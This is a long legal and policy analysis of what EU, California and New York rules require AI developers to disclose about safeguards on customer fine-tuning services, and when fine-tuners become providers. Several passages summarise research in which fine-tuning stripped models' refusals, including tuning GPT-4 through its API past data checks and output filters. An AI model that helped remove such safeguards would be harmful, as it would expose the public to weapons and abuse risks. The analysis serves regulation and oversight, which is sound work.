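If the company took the narrower view and sent no update in April, a routine one might still be due. Signatories must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, which here means by July. They can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, so the same argument would arise again. The routine duty does not cover a signatory's less capable models, which may be the only ones it lets customers fine-tune.

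The public might see nothing in April. If the company judged publication necessary, it would have to summarise the update, including the new mitigations. It could satisfy Measure 10.2 with a sentence or two saying that it vets customers, screens their data and tests tuned models. If it had a security or commercial reason, it could leave out the severity thresholds, the success rate of attacks in its tests and the names of the risks its filter looks for. Readers would learn that safeguards exist but would have little basis for judging whether they work.

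### Harms outside the four specified risks

The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A signatory that filtered data only for categories like Microsoft's could have good protection against offensive chatbots but little to report about these four risks.

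Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, considering harms such as hateful content, discrimination and child sexual abuse material. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Much weaker models can write racist abuse after tuning, so a company could reasonably conclude that this harm, though serious, is not a systemic risk. The chapter would then not require the company to describe its safeguards against such abuse, even to the AI Office.

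### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

A signatory has fewer duties for a systemic-risk model that resembles one it already considers safe. The new model must score no higher than the safe one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must raise no materially different risk scenario. The two must also have no known difference, in safety mitigations or anything else, that would foreseeably make the new model materially riskier. For such a model, the signatory need not publish a summary of the Model Report, update the report every six months or commission outside evaluations. It must still produce the Model Report and justify using the exemption in it.

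This exemption could take many tuning services out of public view, because vendors often offer tuning on smaller models that score below their best. But benchmark scores for the untuned model are weak evidence of what it will do after a customer has trained it. If customers can tune the new model but could not tune the older one, that is a known difference that may well increase the risk. A careful signatory should then claim the exemption only if its safeguards make up for the difference.

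Another weakness is that a model that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 can qualify as the safe model without having gone through the chapter's full risk assessment. The signatory must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, but it need not have tested the model against fine-tuning attacks.

### Versions that customers make

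The chapter's glossary says one model may have many versions, including "versions fine-tuned for different purposes", but it doesn't specify who does the tuning. It defines "use" of a model to include use by the signatory and by others. Measure 7.1 requires the Model Report to describe the versions that are on the market or in use, and any differences in their risks and mitigations. Read literally, this requirement could cover every version a customer has fine-tuned, including those for handling support tickets.

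The Commission's approach to model families suggests otherwise, because a family includes only versions made by the provider or on its behalf. It is unsettled whether a hosted tuning job meets that test, as it is for the documentation under Article 53. A sensible middle course would be for the provider to describe customers' versions as a group and report test results for a sample of them.

Whether a customer's tuned version still counts as the signatory's model makes little difference to what the signatory must disclose about its safeguards. The original model must withstand fine-tuning attacks in any case, and the signatory must explain to the AI Office how it does so. The question matters more for incident reporting, because signatories must report serious incidents to which "their model" has led, directly or indirectly. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption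 of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. Later reports must analyse the root cause, including any failure of the mitigations, and could give the AI Office its most candid account of a tuning service's weaknesses. A signatory that trained the tuned version and ran it on its own servers would have a weak argument for not reporting on the ground that the version was no longer its model, since the duty also covers incidents to which its model led indirectly.

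### Official guidance so far

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the chapter's Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. Its interpretation draws on the wording, surrounding text and purpose of each measure, and it ends with a checklist for companies. No comparable study seems to have appeared on Commitments 5, 7 or 10, which cover mitigations, Model Reports and publication.

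Other official work is related but does not settle the question. The AI Office has reported on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of external evaluators. In July 2026 it told signatories how analysing a model's use after release can help them assess risk, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. That advice would suit a vendor that hosts its customers' tuned models, but CADE's summary does not mention fine-tuning.

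The AI Office could clear up much of the doubt without amending the Code, because the chapter requires readers to interpret it in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act. The Office could state in a short note that opening a tuning service counts as a deliberate change to a model, and that a Model Report should cover customers' versions as a group.

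## When does a customer who fine-tunes a model take on a provider's duties in the EU?

A customer who fine-tunes a general-purpose model can become its provider under the AI Act and have to produce its own documentation. Very few will, because the European Commission generally expects this only when the tuning uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. Article 25, a separate rule, has no compute threshold and can apply to a customer who tunes a model for a sensitive use such as hiring.

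### From a line in a recital to a test

Recital 97 of the Act states that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". Neither the recital nor the articles specify how much modification that takes, or when the person who made the changes becomes a provider. The European Commission addressed this in its July 2025 guidelines, borrowing the idea from EU product law that a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. Under the guidelines, a downstream modifier (someone other than the original provider who changes the model) becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

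A software firm tuning a model to answer support tickets would struggle to apply that test, so the Commission added an indicative compute threshold. Under it, the firm counts as a provider if its modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the firm cannot be expected to know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

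*EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the consultation draft with the final guidelines, notes that the criterion applies only to modifiers and never to the original provider. It therefore applies to a customer only if the customer counts as the modifier, which is uncertain when another company runs the tuning job.

The criterion comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding. The Commission can amend or withdraw them without new legislation, though the official download page still offered the July 2025 text in May 2026. The Commission describes the criterion as "primarily forward-looking", because few modifications meet it today, and says its approach may change with the technology and the market. A company planning a very large tuning run should check for a newer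 version first.

### The numbers for one tuning job

Suppose the software firm tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 30 million tokens, twice as much data as in the earlier example. By the usual formula, the job takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^7), or about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. The model's developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, using 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about 170,000 times what the firm used.

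The number of parameters is the same in the original training and in the tuning, so it cancels out when their compute is compared. The firm would therefore have to train on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did, which here means more than 5 trillion. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses less compute per token, it would need about 7.5 trillion.

The fallbacks give very different results for a model of the same size:

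| What the customer knows about the original model | Threshold in FLOP | Tokens needed to reach it | Multiple of the 30-million-token job |
|---|---|---|---|
| It took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5 trillion | 170,000 |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | 79 billion | 2,600 |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7.9 trillion | 260,000 |

Even the lowest threshold is far beyond what an ordinary customer would reach. Reaching 79 billion tokens would take about 600 training files of 512 megabytes each, Microsoft's maximum file size.

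However, the lower fallback has the odd effect of making customers more likely to become providers if the developer keeps its training compute secret. For this model, the fallback is 63 times lower than the threshold that would apply if the customer knew the compute. The Act doesn't list training compute among the facts a provider must give to firms building on its model. Customers can often estimate it for an open-weight model whose developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens, but customers of a closed model may not have the figures they need. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent.

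Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines do not settle whether a customer's successive modifications of the same model count together. The guidelines count training compute cumulatively when they classify systemic-risk models, which is a reason to do the same here. The question hardly matters for the software firm, which would have to run the same job every month for about 220 years to reach even the lowest threshold. It matters more for a company that extends a model's training in several large stages, perhaps to teach it a new language.

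Some kinds of tuning also use more compute than the size of the dataset suggests. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model generates many answers and the training rewards the better ones. For systemic-risk models, the Commission counts the compute used to generate non-public training data, including data the developer then discards. A customer that generated a hundred answers to keep ten would count the compute used for all hundred, but not the compute used to test the finished model.

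### What a customer above the threshold must disclose

Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification, so the new provider must give the authorities, and firms that build on the tuned model, documentation of only what it changed and which data it added. Its copyright policy and public summary need to cover only the added data. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU. It can presumably use the open-source exemption, as any other provider can.

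These documents would describe the customer's own tuning. They would not have to describe safeguards against further tuning by others, because the basic duties don't require this of the original provider either. The public would get only a summary of the added data.

The duties are much heavier if the original model carries systemic risk. The European Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. The guidelines explicitly limit only the basic duties to the modification. That limit would be hard to apply to a risk assessment, because the danger of a tuned model depends on what the original could already do.

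A modifier that signed the Code of Practice would have to explain to the AI Office how its mitigations withstand fine-tuning attacks, just as the original developer would. The public would get at most a summary of that explanation.

A customer could also turn an ordinary model into a systemic-risk one by bringing its total training compute above 10^25 FLOP. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this would take another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 8.8 trillion tokens of further training, which is well past the one-third criterion. But if the original training took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a customer adds 1.5 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25 even though the customer has added only a sixth of the original compute. The customer isn't a provider by the Commission's criterion, and the original developer's version is still below the threshold. The guidelines do not deal with this case. The customer might still count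 as a provider, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the 10^25 presumption is in the Act itself.

These duties apply to a customer above the threshold only if it has also placed the model on the market, but keeping the model in-house may not be enough to avoid them. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that recital 97 exempts a company using its own model for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others, the use does not affect people's rights, and the model does not carry systemic risk. CERRE finds each condition vague. For example, a back-office model can gradually become essential to a customer-facing service without the company ever supplying it to anyone. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that an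 in-house model is out of scope.

### Can a small tuning job make someone a provider?

Because the one-third figure is indicative, a modification that uses little compute could arguably also count. Suppose someone uses 10^19 FLOP to train away a systemic-risk model's refusals to help with biological weapons. The Commission's underlying test is whether there is a significant change in systemic risk, and this looks like one. Orrick notes that factors other than compute could show a significant change. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, another law firm's guide, also treats the significant change as the core test and the compute figure as a rule of thumb.

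The Commission's own explanations suggest otherwise. Its FAQ says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the Commission is right that adding refusals does not stop a model from presenting systemic risk, then removing them arguably does not create a new risk in the legal sense.

The guidelines also justify shifting the Article 55 duties to a modifier on the ground that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. But a company that sells tuning can foresee that some customers will weaken its model's refusals, and the Code of Practice requires signatories to prepare for that. So the Commission will probably leave the duties with the original provider in most cases. It could still apply the broader reading to someone who deliberately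 removed a dangerous model's protections and put the result on the market, since the text of the test allows it.

### The case for a high threshold

The main advantage of the compute threshold is legal certainty. A firm can calculate its compute before it starts fine-tuning, and most can see immediately that they are far below the threshold. The European Commission also presents the threshold in its FAQ as a way to let most developers build on existing models without excessive regulatory burden.

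There are many such developers. Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of earlier ones. Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, some of which might leave the market or ignore the rules. A regulator would need far more staff to find the firms that ignored them. Safety work could also get worse if thousands of firms without the necessary expertise had to do it.

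The Commission also argues that the threshold should be relative to the original compute because a fixed one would be harsher on people who modify large models. Tuning a large model on a given dataset takes more compute than tuning a small one. This is a good reason to scale the threshold with the number of parameters, but not with the amount of original training data, which also raises the threshold. If two models have the same number of parameters, but one was trained on 3 trillion tokens and the other on 15 trillion, a customer can tune the second on five times as much data before becoming a provider.

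### Why compute is a poor measure of change

The basic objection is that a little training can change a model a lot. Williams and colleagues cite research in which people undid models' safety training at relatively low cost while largely preserving their capabilities. In one experiment, researchers tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through its API to act on harmful instructions, evading checks on the training data and filters on inputs and outputs. In another, tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened models' protections by accident.

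A modifier can also change a model's capabilities significantly with far less than a third of the original compute. Williams and colleagues describe work by Davidson and colleagues, who measured improvements made after training by how much extra training compute would have had the same effect. Most of the techniques improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Some of these techniques only give the model tools or better prompts, without fine-tuning, so the figures do not show what a typical tuning job achieves.

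*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) is a study by outside experts, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and its conclusions are not necessarily the Commission's. It starts from how much a model's behaviour changes and treats compute as one possible proxy for that change. Others are the cost of the modification, the amount and variety of data, and the size of the update to the weights. The researchers argue that no proxy can be trusted without experiments. Two methods may use very different amounts of compute for the same effect; LoRA, for example, uses less than full fine-tuning. Adding a skill to a model is also much harder than removing one, so the same amount of compute may have a far greater effect when it is used to remove a skill. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to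 save memory, can also change a model's behaviour, but compute is not a useful measure of that change.

The study proposes an experiment to test compute as a proxy for changes in a model's capabilities. Researchers would apply one method, such as supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, to several models, systematically vary the amount of data or compute, and measure how much each model's capabilities changed. If compute predicted the change well, a regulator could set a compute threshold for that method. The study reports no such results and suggests no number, so it neither supports nor refutes a threshold of one third.

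### Measuring behaviour directly

Pacchiardi and colleagues also describe two ways to measure the change itself. The first scores both models in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the differences:

distance = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

Here *a* is the original model's score in each domain and *b* is the tuned model's. If the original scores 4, 3, 5 and 2, and the tuned model scores 4, 4, 5 and 1, the distance is 2. A regulator would choose a distance beyond which the tuned model counts as new. The guidelines leave open how to treat repeated tuning. This measure would resolve that, because successive changes add up as long as they do not reverse each other.

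The second method compares the two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Models that are both very accurate will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement one would expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the models agree 85 per cent of the time and would agree 40 per cent of the time by chance, the similarity is 0.45 / 0.6, or 0.75. A score of 1 means they always choose the same answer with full confidence, and 0 means they are no more alike than unrelated models.

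The study prefers the first method because the Act defines general-purpose models by their wide range of abilities. This would be a serious weakness for fine-tuning safeguards. If a customer trains away a model's refusals, its ability to answer questions about pathogens may not change, so its capability scores could stay the same while it becomes much more dangerous. The study acknowledges that a model's propensities, and so its risk, can change while its capabilities do not. It suggests adding propensities to the profile but leaves that for future work. The second method could look at a specific area, but only if someone wrote questions that revealed whether the model would help with a harmful request.

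Cost is also a problem. The paper predicts that direct testing will be "moderately burdensome", and a small firm with 50 training examples might well pay more for the testing than for the tuning.

### A test based on altered safeguards

Williams and colleagues would consider how the modifier affected the model's protections. They want duties for original developers, and would also have governments issue voluntary guidance and watch for harm caused by modified models. If these measures proved insufficient, they suggest duties for a narrow group of modifiers.

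To be in that group, a company would have to modify a model that the law already regulates. It would have duties if it had intentionally or knowingly made significant changes to the model's safeguards, or if it had other reasons to believe that the modification could have created an unacceptable risk. Those reasons might include a warning from the original developer, a large gain in the model's skill at high-risk tasks, or heavy use of compute. The company would register with an authority, describe the modification and its plans for the model, and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken measures to reduce it.

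This suits fine-tuning much better than a compute threshold does. It would cover a person who spent a few dollars training away a model's refusals, but normally not the software firm with its support tickets. It resembles the practice in aviation, which Williams and colleagues use as a comparison. A company that alters a certified aircraft must get a supplemental certificate covering the effect of the change on the whole aircraft.

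The word "knowingly" is a weak point. If the software firm tested its tuned model and found that the refusals had weakened, it would arguably have to register before using it. If it never tested the model, it could say it did not know. The rule might discourage customers from running tests they ought to run, unless it also required testing or the tuning service ran the tests and told the customer the results. People who deliberately build a dangerous model are also unlikely to register, although the duty would give the authorities grounds to act against them. The proposed disclosure would go to an authority, so the public would not necessarily learn anything.

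### Article 25 and high-risk systems

Article 25 concerns AI systems, the finished products companies build around models. The Act classes a system as high-risk if it serves certain purposes in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data, human oversight and robustness.

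Fine-tuning can make a customer the provider of a high-risk system in two ways. The customer may make a "substantial modification" to a system that is already high-risk. The Act defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The customer may also change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Neither route depends on the amount of compute used, so a job of 10^19 FLOP may be enough.

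CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a high-risk system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos, and uses it to choose staff for promotion. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification, and the retailer would then need a new conformity assessment. It is less sure about a retailer that only retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications, although retraining could change how the system treats different demographic groups.

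CERRE wants the AI Office to publish criteria and examples. It suggests that the guidance list fine-tuning on different data and changes to safeguards, such as replacing guardrails or altering safety thresholds, as changes that may affect compliance. Under this proposal, the legal test would cover the weakening of a model's protections much more directly than the one-third criterion does. CERRE also urges the AI Office to leave routine updates outside the rule. The members that gave support or input to the series include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which sells tuning, though CERRE states that the views are the author's alone.

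An original provider can spare its customers some of these duties by including expected changes in its first assessment. This may be difficult for fine-tuning. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that reliably limits in advance how much a given amount of tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon. A provider could more easily approve retraining on the same kind of data, followed by set tests, than tuning on any data a customer supplies.

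The second route does not require tuning. In another of CERRE's examples, a company builds a tool that filters job applicants by sending their CVs to a general-purpose system with a carefully written prompt. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because of the tool's purpose. The case is less clear if personnel staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs and then rank the candidates themselves.

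A new provider must write technical documentation and register its system in an EU database. The documentation would have to show that the tuned system is suitable for hiring or promotion, so it might well include tests of the model after tuning. It would contain little about how the tuning service vets its other customers or screens their data. The high-risk rules do not start until December 2027 at the earliest.

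The new provider may need information that only the original provider has. Article 25(2) requires the original provider to cooperate closely and supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A vendor could therefore avoid this duty by including such a statement in its terms. Article 25(4), which requires suppliers to agree in writing what information they will provide, has no such exception. CERRE considers it unclear whether a vendor that has banned high-risk uses must still help when a customer builds its system into a high-risk product.

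## What do California's and New York's frontier AI laws require developers to publish about fine-tuning?

California and New York rely more on publication than the EU, whose rules send most information about fine-tuning safeguards to regulators. Both states' laws require the largest AI developers to publish a general account of how they manage catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model. Neither law mentions fine-tuning services. A large developer that lets customers fine-tune a frontier model probably has to publish something about its safeguards if the tuning could contribute to a catastrophe, but in California a sentence or two may be enough.

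California's governor signed the TFAIA on 29 September 2025 and had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text with one that mostly copies California's. It also adopted California's revenue test for large developers and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

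### Which developers and models the laws cover

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) and the amended New York text define foundation and frontier models almost identically. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. It is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation used about a sixteenth of that.

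A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or started to train a frontier model, and has used or intends to use that much computing power. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Catastrophic risk has a long definition, which decides most of what a developer must write about. It means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have done one of these things:

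- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Most of what can go wrong with fine-tuning falls outside this definition of catastrophic risk. Neither law covers an insurer's tuned model that starts insulting customers. A developer could also publish nothing about any category in Microsoft's data filter, such as hate and self-harm, without omitting anything about catastrophic risk. The definition may not even cover a hacker who tunes a model to write attack code and directs the attack himself, because the item on cyberattacks applies only when no human meaningfully oversees the model. The clearest case it does cover is a customer who trains away a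 model's refusals to help with a pathogen. Even then, information does not count if anyone could find it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model.

The publication duties also apply only to frontier models. The European Commission treats all versions from one large pre-training run as a single model, but the state laws contain no such rule. A frontier developer that separately trains a small model with 10^25 FLOP and sells fine-tuning only for that model would have no frontier model in its tuning service.

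### Does offering fine-tuning count as deployment?

Under both laws, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets someone outside the company use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. Letting outsiders modify the model is enough on its own, so a developer that releases weights for others to tune has plainly deployed it.

A closed-model vendor that changes a model to a customer's order seems to make it available for modification in the ordinary sense, even if the customer only uploads a file and the vendor's machines do the rest. The definition of deployment does not require the customer to hold the weights. Even if the vendor argued that its customers never modify anything, they use the tuned model once the job is done, and making a model available for use is also deployment.

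Making a model available primarily to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. This exception would cover a vendor that lets outside testers use its tuning system before launch to try to remove the model's refusals. It should not cover access for ordinary tuning customers, because they want a product for their own business.

The definition of deployment matters because catastrophic risk includes risk from deployment. If a vendor lets customers fine-tune a model and can foresee that one might train it to give weapons advice, the resulting risk comes from the vendor's deployment as well as the customer's misuse.

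### What the framework must contain

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects. None of the ten expressly requires an account of fine-tuning safeguards, but several leave room for one:

| Subject of the framework | Do safeguards on customer tuning have to appear? |
|---|---|
| Use of national and international standards and industry best practices | May appear, if a standard the developer follows covers tuning |
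| Thresholds for deciding whether a model has dangerous capabilities | May appear, for example if testers tune the model before measuring it |
| Mitigations based on the results of those assessments | Disputed: required where tuning could lead to catastrophic risk, or left to the developer |
| Review of assessments and mitigations when deciding to deploy | May appear, and hard to leave out if the decision is whether to offer tuning |
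| Use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations | May appear, if outsiders test the tuning service |
| Updates, and how the developer decides that a model is "substantially modified" | The criterion must appear; safeguards need not |
| Security of unreleased weights | Not mentioned; the item concerns theft and unauthorised changes |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | May appear, if the developer monitors tuned models |
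| Internal governance | Not mentioned |
| Risks from the developer's own internal use | Not mentioned |

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that dropped a promise to screen all tuning data would have to explain this publicly if the change was material. The EU's Code of Practice has no equally definite requirement for public disclosure.

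### Do the mitigations have to include tuning safeguards?

The item on mitigations requires developers to describe how they approach "applying mitigations to address the potential for catastrophic risks". One can read this as covering safeguards on fine-tuning wherever fine-tuning could lead to such a risk. The definitions support that reading, since deployment includes offering a model for modification and catastrophic risk includes risk from deployment. If customers could pay to have a model's refusals weakened, a framework that described only those refusals would omit the mitigations that matter most for those customers.

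The TFAIA's purpose also supports this reading. California's legislature found that not all developers were providing "consistent and sufficient" reporting, and called for mandatory, standardised and objective reporting. Reports would be inconsistent if one tuning vendor described its safeguards and a rival with the same business did not. The act also requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes.

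The opposing reading leaves the choice to the developer. The statute requires a company to describe how it *approaches* applying mitigations, which sounds like a request for a method, and it doesn't list mitigations that a framework must discuss. The mitigations must be based on the company's own assessments, using capability thresholds that it defines. A company might conclude that its model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon even if the model doesn't refuse, and would then have no fine-tuning risk to mitigate.

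Legislators also named specific dangers, including models that circumvent oversight during internal use and the theft of unreleased weights. They mentioned "unauthorized modification" of weights, but only for unreleased models, and did not mention modification that a developer authorises and charges for.

The risk-based reading is better on whether a framework must mention fine-tuning at all. If a developer's assessment finds that customers could tune a model into giving expert help with a weapon, its safeguards against that are mitigations based on the assessment, and an account of its approach that ignored them would be incomplete. But the opposing reading is stronger on how much detail the framework must include. A developer could probably write only "we screen fine-tuning data and test tuned models for catastrophic risks" in its California framework, without stating what the screen looks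 for, how many harmful files get through or whether the company vets customers. A developer that never assessed tuning could be harder to challenge than one that did, because the duty depends on the results of the developer's own assessments.

New York requires more detail than California. California's framework must describe how the developer "approaches" the ten subjects, while the New York State Senate's text of the amended act requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A single sentence on data screening is hard to call detailed. But because the subjects are the same, a developer could still argue that its detailed account of mitigations need not cover each way it sells the model. Most large developers will presumably publish one framework for both states, so New York's standard may also give Californians more detail from January 2027.

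Large developers also have a reason to put less detail in their frameworks, because they can be fined for breaking them. If a developer writes that it tests every tuned model before release, one skipped test could be a violation, whereas a promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" is much easier to keep.

### What the transparency report must contain

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. The report gives the developer's website, a way for people to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on use.

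The website, contact details, release date, languages and output types have nothing to do with safeguards. The intended uses might include tuning. The restrictions are the most useful of these items, because a company would have to publish a ban on tuning the model for weapons work if the ban applied to all customers. A rule that only vetted customers may tune the model could count as a condition on use, although a company might say the rule was not generally applicable because it affected only one service. The company need not publish how it enforces either rule.

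A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and other steps it took to fulfil its framework for that model. Tuning safeguards may appear in any of these summaries. They must appear among the "other steps" if the framework commits the company to them, for example by promising to test tuned versions before launch. A vague framework therefore lets the company publish less specific reports for every later model. Developers can include all this in the system cards or model cards that many of them already issue with new models.

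### When does a modified model need a new report?

A developer must also publish a report when it deploys "a substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. Neither law defines the phrase, but a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to qualify. It could base that decision on extra compute, gains on dangerous-capability tests, or changes to the model's safeguards. Only the safeguards criterion would reliably detect a model whose refusals have weakened while its abilities stayed the same.

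Read literally, the duty could apply to a customer's tuned model. The vendor modifies the model and makes it available to the customer, a third party, so if the change is substantial, the vendor is deploying a substantially modified version and would have to publish a report before the customer could use it. This would be unworkable with thousands of customers, and many reports would reveal something about a customer's private project. A vendor will almost certainly set its criterion for a substantial change so that ordinary tuning jobs do not meet it. A court would probably accept that criterion for a model that sorts support tickets, but less readily for one whose protections the vendor knew a customer had removed.

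The company in the earlier example, which launches a model in January 2027 and opens it to tuning in April, would have less to do under the state laws than under the EU Code. Making the model available for modification in April is a new way of deploying it. But the company probably owes no new report, because reports are due for new or substantially modified models, and the weights have not changed. If its framework promises a review of mitigations before every decision to deploy, the company must carry out that review in April but need not publish the outcome.

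For the same reason, newly allowing customers to fine-tune a frontier model that was on sale before the TFAIA took effect does not by itself require the developer to publish a transparency report. The developer's framework must still cover the model, because the framework applies to all the developer's frontier models, old or new.

### What a developer may leave out

Developers may redact the published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

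Suppose a vendor's framework states the score at which its filter rejects a training file. The vendor could redact the score on public safety grounds, but it would have to tell readers that it had removed a threshold and why. It would struggle to justify hiding the filter's existence on the same grounds.

These redaction rules have a limited effect because they apply only to text that a developer has written and then removed. A company that never mentions its filter doesn't have to explain the omission, so readers could learn more from a redacted document than from one with no redactions. The duty to keep the full text probably helps investigators more than the public, because neither statute requires developers to routinely send regulators the unredacted framework.

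### False and misleading statements

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

The ban extends beyond the framework and the transparency report, and could apply to a sales page, a blog post or a customer guide. A vendor that falsely told customers it tested every tuned frontier model for its ability to help with biological weapons, when it ran no such tests, would be in breach even if nothing had required it to discuss tuning.

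The ban on misleading statements may matter more for tuning than the ban on false ones. A developer might write, accurately, that its model refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests. If it also sells a tuning service that it knows can remove those refusals, the figure misleads readers about the risk. The developer would be safer adding that the result applies to the untuned model and saying what it does about tuned ones. The ban can therefore create a reason to disclose tuning safeguards even though the list of required contents does not. A developer that said nothing about refusals or tuning would not clearly breach the ban.

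In both states, smaller frontier developers must publish the basic report and tell the truth, but the penalties for these breaches apply only to large frontier developers. Other laws, such as California's general law on unfair competition, may still apply to a smaller developer's statements. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's November 2026 suit against OpenAI, cites that law and one other statute on its cover.

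### Does a light fine-tuner become a frontier developer?

Each law's operative text mentions fine-tuning only once, in the rule for counting compute, and it is unclear how far that rule extends. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and releases the weights. A large insurer then fine-tunes the model to sort claims, using 10^19 FLOP, which adds less than a ten-millionth to the total. If the rule makes the insurer a frontier developer, its revenue makes it a large frontier developer, and it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

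Two definitions cause the difficulty. A model's compute includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model. But whether someone is a frontier developer depends on whether the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use" to train a frontier model meets the law's technical specifications.

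On one reading, the compute used to train the original model counts toward the insurer's total. Fine-tuning is a form of training, so the insurer has trained a model, and that model's total is above 10^26 FLOP because it includes the original run. The definition of a frontier developer refers back to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, which include the counting rule. The phrase "a preceding foundation model" also does not require that the same company built the earlier model.

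On the other reading, only the insurer's own compute matters. The definition refers to compute "the person has used", and the insurer used 10^19 FLOP, so it would have to run the job ten million times to qualify. The counting rule would still matter when one developer does both stages of training. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and later adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the rule adds the two together, and the total passes the threshold.

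Even if compute were inherited, the clause about the compute a person has used or "intends to use" would not be redundant. The words "intends to use" are needed to cover a developer that has started training but has not yet passed 10^26 FLOP. This weakens one possible argument for the own-compute reading, which is that the words about what the person has used would otherwise add nothing, since anyone who had trained a frontier model would already be covered.

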